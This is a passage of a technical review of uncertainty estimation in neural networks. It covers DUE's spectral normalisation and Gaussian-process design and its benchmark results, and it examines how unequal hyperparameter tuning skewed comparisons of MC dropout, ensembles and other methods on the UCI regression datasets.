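With $c = 0.5$, a block multiplies the distance between two inputs by between 0.5 and 1.5, so different inputs keep different features.

Spectral normalisation applies the Lipschitz bound $c$ to each layer separately. A weight matrix $W$ stretches a vector by at most its largest singular value $\sigma_{\max}$, so at each training step the method replaces $W$ with $W\min(1, c/\sigma_{\max})$. If $\sigma_{\max}$ is 6 and $c$ is 3, every weight in the layer is halved. DUE estimates $\sigma_{\max}$ with one round of power iteration per training step, which multiplies a vector by the matrix. For convolutions with kernels larger than $1 \times 1$, it uses an approximation that can underestimate $\sigma_{\max}$, so the layer may slightly exceed the bound.

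Batch normalisation can undo this limit. It multiplies channel $i$ by $\gamma_i/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_i}$, where $\gamma_i$ is a learned scale and $\mathrm{Var}_i$ is the channel's variance. A channel with $\gamma_i = 1$ and variance 0.01 therefore stretches distances tenfold. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured 15 Wide ResNets trained without spectral normalisation and found factors of up to about 12, with 95% of channels above 1. For this reason, DUE also applies the bound to batch normalisation, by scaling down $\gamma$.

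The inequality guarantees nothing in DUE's image experiments, for two reasons. First, the lower limit is useful only when $c$ is below 1, and the experiments use a bound of 3. Even at $c = 1$, the function $g(x) = -x$ gives $f(x) = x + g(x) = 0$ for every input. Second, the network reduces the 3,072 numbers in an image to 640 features, and *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that no function to a lower-dimensional space can be bi-Lipschitz. At any image, there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which a small change leaves the features unchanged to first order. The DUE paper lists downsampling as a limitation.

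Smith and colleagues offer a weaker explanation for the method's good results. Downsampling discards fine detail but keeps an image's low spatial frequencies, its broad patterns of light and dark. If $g$ shrinks low-frequency differences, adding $g(x)$ to $x$ can't cancel them, so they remain in the final features. In small Wide ResNets trained on FashionMNIST, this condition held in every case tested with bounds below 1. It held in at least 98% of cases with a bound of 3, and in 86% to 100% without spectral normalisation, depending on the block. Smith and colleagues also constructed pairs of very different images with nearly the same features, so collapse remains possible even if it is rare among natural images.

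### Training and prediction

Training has four steps.

1. Pass 1,000 random training images through the untrained network. Group their features into $m$ clusters and put the first inducing points at the cluster centres.
2. Set the initial length scale to the average distance between those features.
3. For each batch, apply spectral normalisation, compute the features and evaluate the Gaussian process on them.
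4. Compute the ELBO and update the network, the kernel's parameters and the inducing points together, with one learning rate.

For regression, the Gaussian process gives a mean and a variance directly. For classification, each class has its own Gaussian process, and DUE draws 32 samples of the class values, applies softmax to each and averages the results. The network runs only once, so the samples add very little computation.

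Averaging the class probabilities over the 32 samples brings uncertainty about the function into the prediction. Suppose one class's value exceeds the other's by exactly 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. If the difference is instead equally likely to be 6 or −2, its mean is still 2, but the average probability falls to 0.56. DUE's uncertainty score is the entropy of this average, so it also includes aleatoric uncertainty. One could also compute mutual information from the samples, but the original experiments use entropy.

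SNGP (Spectral-normalised Neural Gaussian Process), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, has a backbone similar to DUE's but approximates the Gaussian process with random Fourier features, which turn it into a linear model with a fixed number of weights. As data accumulate, the uncertainty about every weight shrinks, and so does the uncertainty about predictions everywhere, including in regions without data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues fitted both methods to a one-dimensional curve. Outside the data, SNGP's uncertainty was large with 1,000 training points and very small with a million, while DUE's stayed about the same.

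### How the original experiments chose the settings

On CIFAR-10, DUE uses a 28-layer Wide ResNet and follows that network's published training recipe, including its dropout rate and weight decay. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls to a fifth of its value after epochs 60, 120 and 160 of 200.

| Setting | Value | How the experimenters chose it | What the choice favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, schedule, dropout, weight decay | Wide ResNet recipe | Copied | Accuracy of an ordinary softmax network |
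| Number of inducing points | 10 | More brought no clear gain in accuracy or NLL | Speed |
| Lipschitz bound | 3 | Lowest value that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy | Distance preservation, as far as accuracy allows |
| Inducing locations, length scale | Learned | Maximising the ELBO | Fit to the training labels |

The evidence for ten inducing points is a comparison of four sizes.

| Inducing points | Accuracy | NLL |
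|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.56% ± 0.04 | 0.187 ± 0.004 |
| 50 | 95.54% ± 0.06 | 0.182 ± 0.002 |
| 100 | 95.35% ± 0.06 | 0.183 ± 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 95.49% ± 0.05 | 0.180 ± 0.001 |

Ten inducing points are probably enough because the network gathers its features into about ten clusters, one per class. A regression task has no such clusters, and the treatment-effect test below uses 100 inducing points for a dataset of about 750 people.

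None of these choices was made using OOD images, so they don't bias the OOD test. But the paper compares different numbers of inducing points only by accuracy and NLL on CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show whether more points would improve OOD detection. It also reports no AUROC for other Lipschitz bounds.

Later experiments show which of DUE's settings are worth tuning again. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) ran DUE with a ResNet-18 and found that a Lipschitz bound of 4 did best on validation data. On CIFAR-100, using separate learning rates for the network and the Gaussian process clearly improved both accuracy and OOD detection compared with DUE's simpler single rate. The choice of kernel hardly mattered, as all five kernels gave accuracies between 71.7% and 71.9% and average OOD AUROCs of about 0.76.

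Copying the separate learning rates is not straightforward because Charpentier and colleagues report two sets for DUE. For their CIFAR experiments on training schemes and pretraining, they give 0.00001 for the network and 0.005 for the Gaussian process, but their table of default settings has 0.0001 for both. They also pretrain the network with a softmax output, which the original DUE doesn't need. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, pretraining on ImageNet raised DUE's average OOD AUROC from 0.800 to 0.902, so every method in a comparison should have the same pretraining.

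### CIFAR-10 against SVHN

The main classification test, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, was also one of DUQ's tests, but here all methods use a Wide ResNet backbone. The figures are averages and standard errors over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 96.6% | 0.967 ± 0.005 |
| DUE | 95.6% | 0.958 ± 0.005 |
| DUQ | 94.9% | 0.940 ± 0.003 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 ± 0.006 |
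| Single softmax network | 96.2% | 0.932 ± 0.008 |

DUE was clearly better than a single network and took about as long to train. It scored 0.009 below the ensemble, a difference not much larger than the standard errors. SV-DKL, an older form of deep kernel learning that places its inducing points on a grid, reached 0.959 with DUE's constrained backbone. The exact arrangement of the inducing points therefore seems to matter little.

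Van Amersfoort and colleagues interpret DUE's lead over SNGP as evidence that inducing points work better than random features. That is plausible, but the two methods differ in more than the approximation, because SNGP also leaves batch normalisation unconstrained.

The table has no row for MC dropout, so we can't tell from it whether DUE does better or worse than MC dropout on images. Because the Wide ResNet recipe already includes dropout, the experimenters could have added this baseline without training another network, by leaving dropout on at prediction time.

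### Predicting the effect of a treatment

An MC dropout model does appear in DUE's regression test. The task is to predict how much a treatment would help a particular person, using data derived from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP). DUE predicts the outcome with treatment, $y_1$, and without it, $y_0$. The estimated effect is the mean of $y_1 - y_0$, and the uncertainty is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_1-y_0) = \mathrm{Var}(y_1)+\mathrm{Var}(y_0)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_1,y_0).$$

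If both outcomes have variance 4 and their covariance is 3, the effect has a variance of 2, because much of the uncertainty about the outcomes cancels.

The experimenters hand some cases to an imagined expert and compute the root mean squared error (RMSE) on the rest. They choose the expert's cases either at random or by highest uncertainty. The second version of the dataset adds a shift between the training and test populations. MC dropout and the ensemble both use TARNet, a standard network for estimating treatment effects.

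| Method | IHDP, random 10% removed | IHDP, most uncertain 10% removed | Shifted IHDP, random 50% removed | Shifted IHDP, most uncertain 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| MC dropout | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Ensemble of five | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |

DUE has the lowest error in every column, including those with random removal, where uncertainty plays no part, so some of its lead comes from better predictions. The relative drop in error from random to uncertainty-based removal is a better measure of how useful the uncertainty estimates are. On ordinary IHDP, this drop was 47% for DUE, 31% for MC dropout and 33% for the ensemble. On the shifted data, it was 36% for DUE, 45% for MC dropout and 32% for the ensemble, so MC dropout's uncertainty was the most useful there for choosing whom to refer.

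The MC dropout results come from an earlier paper by Jesson and colleagues, while van Amersfoort and colleagues ran DUE and the ensemble themselves. The Lipschitz bound here was 0.95 instead of 3, so the inequality for residual blocks does give a positive lower limit in this network.

### Whether the constraint explains the gain

The direct evidence for DUE's constraint comes from comparing two deep kernel methods, SV-DKL and GPDNN, with and without it, again on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Adding the constraint to GPDNN gives DUE.

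| Method | Constrained Wide ResNet, AUROC | Unconstrained VGG-19, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.959 ± 0.001 | 0.498 ± 0.001 |
| GPDNN | 0.958 ± 0.005 | 0.876 ± 0.004 |

VGG-19 is an older convolutional network without residual connections, so the two columns differ in architecture as well as in spectral normalisation. The Wide ResNet is also more accurate (about 95.6% against 93.7%). A plain Wide ResNet with a softmax output and no spectral normalisation scored 0.932 in the main test, well above GPDNN on VGG-19, so the architecture alone could account for much of the gap. The comparison omits GPDNN on a Wide ResNet without spectral normalisation, which would isolate the effect of the normalisation.

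A change of backbone can have an effect this large. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and colleagues (2026) applied the same feature-based score to two frozen networks trained on half of CIFAR-10's classes. Replacing a small convolutional network with a Wide ResNet raised the score's AUROC against SVHN from 0.223 to 0.792. They conclude that feature quality determines how well such scores detect unfamiliar images.

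Charpentier and colleagues came closer to the missing experiment by testing DUE and another single-pass method with no residual connections, with residual connections only, and with both residual connections and spectral normalisation. They credit most of the reduction in feature collapse to the residual connections, although their pictures of collapse come from a two-dimensional example that uses the other method, not DUE. Combining residual connections with spectral normalisation improved OOD detection on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or on images of tissue samples.

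It also made predictions worse on altered versions of the familiar data. For instance, a network that has to preserve colour can learn associations with colour that fail when the digits change colour. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) reports another sign of this drawback. On a recommendation dataset, giving the output layer the raw inputs alongside spectrally normalised features lowered the NLL from 1.404 to 1.372.

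The best evidence that spectral normalisation itself can help comes from tabular data rather than images. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the targets from known distributions, so they could calculate the correct epistemic uncertainty. Estimates from a version of SNGP had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the correct values, against 0.38 for unconstrained deep kernel learning. Those two methods also differ in their output layers, so the researchers retuned eight other neural network methods with spectral normalisation and, as a control, with very strong weight decay.

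For the four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalisation raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.11, and weight decay raised it by at most half as much. Spectral normalisation barely changed the correlation for deep ensembles and MC dropout, as one would expect if their uncertainty comes from disagreement between predictions and not from distances. All the backbones were residual networks, so the gain doesn't come from adding residual connections. However, the eight methods did not include DUE, and these networks don't downsample images.

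### DUE on tropical cyclones

In *Uncertainty Aware Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Estimation from Satellite Data*, Lehmann, Gottschling and colleagues (2024) compared DUE with ordinary deep kernel learning, using the same pretrained ResNet-18 to estimate a storm's wind speed from three consecutive satellite images. According to them, the two methods differ only in spectral normalisation, so the comparison avoids the VGG-19 problem.

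| Method | RMSE (knots) | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network predicting mean and variance | 9.95 | 3.64 | 0.04 |
| DUE | 9.95 | 3.73 | 0.08 |
| MC dropout | 10.23 | 3.81 | 0.16 |
| Deep kernel learning | 12.59 | 3.95 | 0.06 |
| Deep ensemble | 16.19 | 4.15 | 0.05 |

DUE, which uses spectral normalisation, had a much lower prediction error and a better NLL than deep kernel learning without it. However, DUE's overall calibration error was slightly higher, and its uncertainty was less correlated with its errors.

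Lehmann and colleagues also tried rejecting every prediction with an uncertainty above 9 knots. This left DUE with no predictions, while the single network kept 62%. One possible reason is that DUE's regression model, as originally defined, has the same noise variance for every input. If that noise alone exceeds 9 knots, every prediction is rejected, even for images similar to the training data. Choosing a separate threshold for each method, or ranking the predictions by uncertainty, would have been more informative.

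The ensemble's result needs an explanation before anyone uses it to rank DUE above deep ensembles. An ensemble's squared error can't exceed the average squared error of its members, so at least one member must have had an RMSE of 16.19 knots or more, while a single network of the same kind reached 9.95. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the members may have converged to similar solutions, which would explain why averaging didn't help but not why the error rose. Differences in how the members were trained seem a more likely explanation.

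*Causal-EPIG* (2025), another paper on treatment effects, uses DUE to check whether a method for choosing which data to collect still works with a different kind of model. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes DUE, DUQ and SNGP as attractive when predictions must be fast, but cautions that the reliability of such single-pass estimates depends on architecture and training choices.

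## Unequal tuning effort in the UCI regression tests

In DUE's treatment-effect test, the MC dropout results came from another paper. Researchers often reuse published results to save work, but this can hide differences in how much training and tuning each method received. The best-documented case involves ten regression datasets, most of them small, from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. MC dropout ranked higher on them after researchers trained it for longer and retuned it, without changing the method.

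### The original test

Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, designed the test for their own method, PBP, which keeps a Gaussian distribution over each weight. Each task is to predict a number, and the datasets range from 308 examples (the drag on yachts) to 515,345 (the release years of songs). The network has one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest datasets. They trained it for 40 epochs on a random 90% of the data, tested it on the other 10%, and averaged the scores over 20 such splits, or fewer for the two largest datasets.

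In this first comparison, the baselines got more tuning than the new method, PBP. For ordinary backpropagation and an older variational method, Hernández-Lobato and Adams tried 30 hyperparameter settings on every split and kept the one that did best on a validation set made up of a fifth of the training data. PBP adjusts its own hyperparameters, so it ran once. It had the lowest RMSE on six of the ten datasets, but the network trained with ordinary backpropagation did much better on the building energy efficiency dataset, with an RMSE of 1.10 against PBP's 1.80.

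### The same splits with different training

Gal and Ghahramani repeated the test for MC dropout with rates of 0.05 and 0.005. They chose the noise precision $\tau$ by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to pick the next value, and scored each value by its log-likelihood on validation data. Each trial ran for 40 epochs and the final training for ten times as long. MC dropout had a better likelihood than PBP on all ten datasets. They left out of their table the tuned ordinary network, whose RMSE of 1.10 on the energy data was well below MC dropout's 1.66.

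Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained deep ensembles of five networks for 40 epochs per network and copied the PBP and MC dropout figures from the earlier papers. The ensemble had a lower NLL than MC dropout on eight of the ten datasets but a higher RMSE on eight. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the higher RMSE to training on the NLL instead of the squared error. The ensemble's networks also predict a separate variance for each input, whereas MC dropout here uses one noise level for the whole dataset. Some of the ensemble's improvement in NLL may therefore come from a better model of the aleatoric noise.

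Short training may also explain the higher RMSE. The same number of epochs can give very different numbers of weight updates, depending on the batch size. On the Boston house-price data, with 455 training examples, Hernández-Lobato and Adams updated the weights after every example, so 40 epochs gave about 18,200 updates. Gal and Ghahramani trained for 400 epochs in batches of 32, which gave about 6,000. With the ensemble paper's default batch size of 100, its 40 epochs would give only about 200.

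The copied table also contains an error that Gal and Ghahramani later corrected in the original paper. They had overstated their standard errors by a factor of 4.5, for example giving 0.85 instead of 0.19 for the Boston RMSE. The factor is close to $\sqrt{20}$, so the first figures were probably standard deviations over the 20 splits. The ensemble paper still has the larger values. For the energy data, it prints MC dropout's RMSE of 1.66 ± 0.19 and the ensemble's 2.09 ± 0.29 in bold, but not PBP's 1.80 ± 0.05. If the ensemble's ± values are also standard deviations, as their size suggests, its RMSE was more than five standard errors higher than MC dropout's.

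### The 2018 re-run of MC dropout

Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, noticed that later papers had compared methods trained to convergence with baselines trained only briefly. The paper on VMG, a Bayesian network with a matrix Gaussian distribution over its weights, made this comparison using the old MC dropout results. The HS-BNN and PBP-MV papers compared their methods only with VMG, so they relied on the weak baseline indirectly.

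Mukhoti and colleagues re-ran MC dropout on nine of the datasets, leaving out the largest because tuning on it would take too long. They ran two versions, both trained for 4,000 epochs. In the first, they chose the hyperparameters by Bayesian optimisation, as in the original. In the second, they tried a grid of values for $\tau$ and dropout rate and kept the pair that did best on a validation set.

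On the energy data, longer training lowered the RMSE from 1.66 to 1.08, and the grid search lowered it to 0.54. VMG had scored 0.54 and PBP-MV 0.45. The table gives the NLL for all nine datasets. The deep ensemble column comes from the ensemble paper, not the re-run.

| Dataset | MC dropout, 2016 | MC dropout, 4,000 epochs and grid search | VMG | PBP-MV | Deep ensemble, 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
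| Boston housing | 2.46 | 2.40 | 2.46 | 2.54 | 2.41 |
| Concrete strength | 3.04 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 3.04 | 3.06 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.99 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | −0.95 | −1.14 | −1.10 | −1.28 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.80 | −4.45 | −2.46 | −4.85 | −5.63 |
| Power plant | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.79 |
| Protein structure | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.84 | 2.77 | 2.83 |
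| Red wine quality | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.64 | 1.18 |

MC dropout beats VMG on three datasets and ties on one with the 2016 figures, but beats it on seven with the new figures. PBP-MV still does slightly better than MC dropout, with a lower NLL on five of the nine datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that several methods were wrongly claimed to be state of the art when they were introduced.

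The deep ensemble leads on seven datasets with the 2016 figures and on five with the new ones, although some of the gaps are only 0.01. In the newer comparison, the ensemble has had less training, so the results don't show that the two methods are about equally good.

The re-run also has weaknesses. Mukhoti and colleagues copied the figures for VMG, HS-BNN and PBP-MV from those methods' papers, so they matched them in training to convergence but not in the number of settings tried. They don't report how many settings were in their own grid. Gal, one of the colleagues, also co-invented MC dropout, although the code is public and anyone can check the result.

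Gal and Ghahramani had already tested longer training before 2018. In October 2016 they added a table of results for ten times as many epochs, in which the energy RMSE was 1.09. In the same table, adding a second hidden layer lowered the RMSE on the protein data from 4.27 to 3.62. PBP-MV, the best rival method in the re-run, scored 3.94 with one layer, so the extra layer made more difference on that dataset than the choice between MC dropout and PBP-MV.

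### Old figures in later tables

Some later papers use the stronger MC dropout results but do not always update the other baselines. *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) takes the MC dropout results from the re-run to make its comparison fairer, but keeps the original figures for deep ensembles. Its own models train for 2,000 epochs, with 40 rounds of Bayesian optimisation to choose $\tau$. *BALI* (2024) still uses the 20 splits and the small network. It takes improved MC dropout results from the authors' code and copies the other baselines' results from their papers. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a thesis, includes a warning that the results in its UCI table come from several papers whose hyperparameter searches may differ.

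The thesis also argues that researchers have relied too much on UCI data, where the strengths of neural networks matter little, but it argues against dropping regression tests altogether. A regression model can be wrong by an unlimited amount, while a classifier can only choose the wrong class. Much recent work also tests only image classification.

The standard splits are also a poor test of epistemic uncertainty, because the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. *ELBOing Stein* (2024) therefore adds "gap" splits. For each input feature, it sorts the examples by that feature, tests on the middle 10% and trains on the rest. A model with good epistemic uncertainty estimates should be less certain in the gap.

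### What twenty tries are worth

The earlier invented example, in which one method gets twenty tries and its equally good rival gets one, doesn't show how much of the lead is luck. Suppose a method's validation AUROC varies normally across settings, with a mean of 0.930 and a standard deviation of 0.01. One randomly chosen setting scores 0.930 on average. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 20 settings scores about 0.949.

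How much of this gain carries over to test data depends on why the scores vary. Part of the variation comes from lasting differences between settings, and the rest is luck, such as which examples happen to be in the validation set. If $r$ is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences, and both parts are normal, then

$$\text{expected test score} = 0.930 + r\,(\text{best validation score} - 0.930).$$

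| Settings tried | Expected best validation score | Expected test score if $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.930 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.936 |
| 20 | 0.949 | 0.939 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.943 |
| 500 | 0.960 | 0.945 |

The gain of 0.019 from 20 tries carries over in full if $r$ is 1 and not at all if $r$ is 0, in which case the chosen setting is no better than a random one. To estimate $r$, an experimenter can run a few settings several times each and compare the spread within a setting to the total spread. In the DUQ paper, for example, the AUROC of a single softmax network on CIFAR-10 against SVHN had a standard deviation of 0.007 between runs with the same settings. If the total spread were 0.01, luck would account for about half of the variance. Using $r$ to judge how much of the gain carries over assumes that the experimenter retrains the network after choosing its settings. If the experimenter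 tests the chosen network without retraining it, an advantage from lucky starting weights can carry over as well.

With $r = 0.5$, a new method with 20 tries would beat an equally good baseline with one try by 0.009 on fresh test data. Reporting the validation score as the result would overstate this lead by 0.009.

The gains also shrink quickly as the search grows. Going from 20 to 25 settings would raise the expected best validation score by only about 0.001, so small differences in the number of settings tried hardly matter. Comparing a method tuned over one setting with another tuned over 20, or one tuned over 20 with another tuned over 500, is much less reliable.

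Luck is a particular problem with small datasets. In the re-run, the validation set had only 91 examples for Boston housing and 55 for yachts. On Boston housing, the grid search gave a slightly higher RMSE than the original way of choosing settings (2.90 against 2.83), although the difference is smaller than the standard errors.

### Shared settings, published defaults and separate searches

The simplest policy is to use the same settings for every method. This takes little computation, is easy to reproduce and prevents the experimenter from tuning a favoured method more than the others. But the shared settings may suit one method better than another. For instance, DUQ needs weight decay to hold its class centres in place, while deep ensembles have done better with less.

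Shared settings can also fail when the task changes. *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) reused its CIFAR image settings on the UCI data to minimize tuning, but still had to raise the initial spread of the weights because lower values led to overfitting. *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (2019) tested models that put Bayesian linear regression on top of a network's features, and found significantly worse results overall without hyperparameter tuning than with it. Without tuning, every method with two hidden layers performed catastrophically on at least one dataset. A ranking of untuned methods may therefore mostly reflect which of them happened to avoid such a failure.

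Another policy is to give each method the settings from its original paper, which its inventors considered good and many users will start from. But the inventors chose these settings for particular data, a particular network and a particular length of training, so they may not suit a different training recipe. This is a risk in the *probly* benchmark's treatment of DUQ. The policy also favors newer methods, because their inventors chose the defaults more recently and often on the same benchmarks.

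The third option is a separate search for each method with an equal budget. It comes closest to showing what a careful user can achieve with each method, and it would have prevented the mistake in the UCI comparisons. However, an equal number of trials does not make the searches equally thorough. Twenty trials can cover the dropout rate alone in fine steps, but trying every combination of just three values for each of four hyperparameters would take 81. The experimenter also chooses the range to search, and will choose a better one for a method they know well.

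An equal search also gives no credit to a method for needing little tuning. PBP took 13 seconds on Boston housing, while ordinary backpropagation took 677, mainly because it had to run for 30 different settings. Reporting each method's score with default settings next to its score after the search is therefore useful, because the difference shows how much tuning the method needs. For claiming that one method is better than another, though, the separate search is the fairest of these policies, since the other two can make a method look bad just because nobody adjusted it to the task.

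### Which score may choose the settings

Equal hyperparameter searches can still favour one method if the experimenter selects settings by a score that suits it. Accuracy, or RMSE in regression, needs only ordinary validation data, but it doesn't measure the quality of uncertainty estimates, so it can't show which of two equally accurate dropout rates gives better ones.

NLL takes uncertainty into account and is the usual choice for the UCI tests, though it scores the whole prediction and not only the epistemic part. Error detection directly measures how well uncertainty ranks inputs, using the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones. It is noisy for accurate classifiers, since a model with 95% accuracy makes only 50 errors on 1,000 validation images. DUQ's gradient penalty for CIFAR-10 was chosen this way, although the criterion partly rewards detecting ambiguous images.

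None of these criteria uses unfamiliar inputs, and settings that do well on familiar data can do badly on unfamiliar data. Mittal, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling*, tested this with records of intensive-care patients. They trained several methods on a biased sample and measured log loss on patients similar to those in the sample and on patients from outside it. One method, Ensemble+, gives each network in an ensemble a fixed random function, and a hyperparameter called the prior scale sets how strongly that function affects predictions. Lowering the prior scale improved the loss on similar patients but worsened it on the others. Weight decay and stopping time showed similar trends. Tuning these settings on ordinary validation data would therefore have moved them in the wrong direction for unfamiliar patients.

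The obvious remedy is to select settings by OOD detection, but then the choice of unfamiliar data matters. If an experimenter tunes a method on SVHN images and then reports its AUROC on SVHN, the test has leaked into the selection even if the individual images differ, because the settings were chosen for a kind of unfamiliar input that a user would not know in advance. Tuning on a third dataset, as the DUQ paper did for FashionMNIST, avoids this direct leak. But if only one method is tuned this way, part of its lead may come from the extra information.

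Leaks are also easy to miss in the UCI tests because the 20 splits overlap. Each split uses 10% of the data for testing, so about 88% of the examples ($1 - 0.9^{20}$) are in at least one test set. If someone averages the validation scores over all 20 splits to choose a single setting, most test examples will have influenced the choice, because they were training or validation examples in other splits. Hernández-Lobato and Adams avoided this by running a separate search within each split. Their procedure can't prevent a slower leak, in which researchers keep developing methods on the same ten datasets and publish the ones that do well.

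### Ensembles built from the search

A search over hyperparameter settings produces many trained networks, and researchers usually keep only the best one. In *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020) combine some of them instead. They build an ensemble of $K$ networks in four steps.

1. Train networks with randomly chosen hyperparameters, 50 for small models and 100 for larger ones.
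2. Build an ensemble by repeatedly adding the network that most improves its likelihood on validation data. The same network may enter more than once, which gives it more weight.
3. Retrain each selected setting from $K$ random starts.
4. Repeat the selection on these new networks to get the final ensemble.

The members of a hyperparameter ensemble differ in both their hyperparameter settings and their starting weights. The deep ensemble used the best setting from the same random search, so both methods benefited from the search. With four ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-100, the hyperparameter ensemble lowered the NLL from the deep ensemble's 0.971 to 0.925 and raised accuracy from 72.6% to 74.2%. With a larger Wide ResNet, the NLL improved less, from 0.661 to 0.652. On CIFAR-10, the two kinds of ResNet-20 ensemble had nearly the same NLL, at 0.193 and 0.192.

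This comparison is much fairer than one that uses copied figures, but it still has a small imbalance. Wenzel and colleagues chose the deep ensemble's setting based on a single network's performance, but chose the hyperparameter ensemble's members based on how well they worked together. The best weight decay for one network is often too high for an ensemble, so a deep ensemble tuned as a whole might have achieved some of the hyperparameter ensemble's gain.

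*AutoDEUQ* (Egele, Lusch and colleagues, 2021) extends the search to the network's architecture, including the number of units in each layer and the connections between layers. For each UCI dataset, it trains 500 candidate networks and selects five by their combined NLL on validation data. The resulting ensemble did best on eight of the ten datasets. But the paper copied its results for PBP, MC dropout and deep ensembles from the original papers, although the re-run had shown three years earlier that the original figures understated MC dropout's performance.

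The re-run lets us estimate how much this mattered for MC dropout. On the energy data, AutoDEUQ had an RMSE of 0.39, and the copied MC dropout figure was 1.66. Retuning MC dropout with the original small network lowered its RMSE to 0.54, which closes 88% of the gap. On the protein data, retuning closes only about a tenth of the gap between MC dropout's 4.36 and AutoDEUQ's 3.52, although MC dropout with a second hidden layer had already reached 3.62. Much of AutoDEUQ's apparent advantage in RMSE on these two datasets therefore comes from better training or a larger network. Its lead in NLL on the energy data is harder to explain this way, since it scored 0.61 and the retuned MC dropout scored 1.21.

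Egele and colleagues also compared two sets of 500 candidate networks on a sine curve with a wide gap in the data. Networks in the first set had varied settings and architectures, while those in the control set shared one hand-tuned setting and had different starting weights. They selected five networks from each set in the same way. The control ensemble represented epistemic uncertainty poorly, while the varied ensemble became less certain in the gap. This supports the view that varying the settings makes disagreement between members more useful for estimating epistemic uncertainty, at least on a one-dimensional problem where networks with the same settings tend to learn similar functions.

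### Reporting in two papers from 2026

Recent papers still differ in how much they report about tuning. *Beyond a Single Signal* (Ray, 2026) compares a new anomaly detector, SPECTRE-G2, with twelve baselines, including deep ensembles, MC dropout and DUQ. With few exceptions, the baselines share a network with three layers of 128 units, a dropout rate of 0.2, a learning rate of 0.001 and at most 30 epochs of training. Ray averages the results over five random seeds. The paper reports most of the baselines' settings, but it gives no value for DUQ's length scale and doesn't mention its gradient penalty.

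The new detector, SPECTRE-G2, did not have to use the shared settings. Its networks have 256 units per layer, which gives them four times as many weights between hidden layers as the shared settings do, and they train for up to 50 epochs. Ray set several of its hyperparameters in validation experiments and made one depend on the number of input features. The detector also uses artificial unfamiliar data to choose which of its uncertainty signals to use, while only one of the twelve baselines trains on such data. SPECTRE-G2 had the highest average AUROC on 11 of 12 kinds of anomaly, but treating the baselines uniformly doesn't show how much of that lead comes from the larger networks and extra tuning. Giving the deep ensemble the same width and number of epochs would be a simple check.

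In *Beyond Semantics*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predict stress, suicidal thoughts and depression from social media posts. They give the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, but say only that they tuned all the baselines for optimal performance. They don't say which settings they tried, how many, or which score they used to choose among them.

The missing criterion matters because the baselines had good accuracy but were poor at detecting their own errors. On the stress dataset, using only features from a standard language model, MC dropout and the ensemble had accuracies of 81.2% and 81.6%, against 83.5% for the new method. Their AUROCs for detecting their own errors were only 0.534 and 0.576, against 0.813. On the suicide dataset, both AUROCs were slightly below chance (0.5). Tuning for accuracy alone could leave the uncertainty estimates this poor, but so could an unsuitable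 uncertainty score. The baselines separated the stress classes with an AUROC of about 0.90. A classifier that does this well normally makes most of its errors where its probabilities are close to one half, so even the entropy of its predictions should detect errors better than chance. Ruan and colleagues don't specify which uncertainty score they computed for these two baselines, so a reader can't tell whether the methods, the tuning or the score caused the low error-detection AUROCs.

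## Comparing the methods at equal computing cost

The methods use different amounts of computation even when an experimenter tries the same number of settings for each. One training run of DUQ can take as long as training five ordinary networks, while one prediction from an ensemble of five takes about as long as four from DUQ. The experimenter therefore has to decide whether to equalise computation for training or for prediction.

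### Training, prediction, memory and tuning

In the DUQ paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues timed training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. An epoch took 21 seconds for one softmax network, 27 seconds for DUQ without its gradient penalty and 103 seconds for DUQ with it. They listed 105 seconds for an ensemble of five, which is five times the single network's 21. The penalty slows training because it contains a gradient that training has to differentiate again. In prediction, which doesn't use the penalty, DUQ was only 25% slower than one network and about four times as fast as the ensemble.

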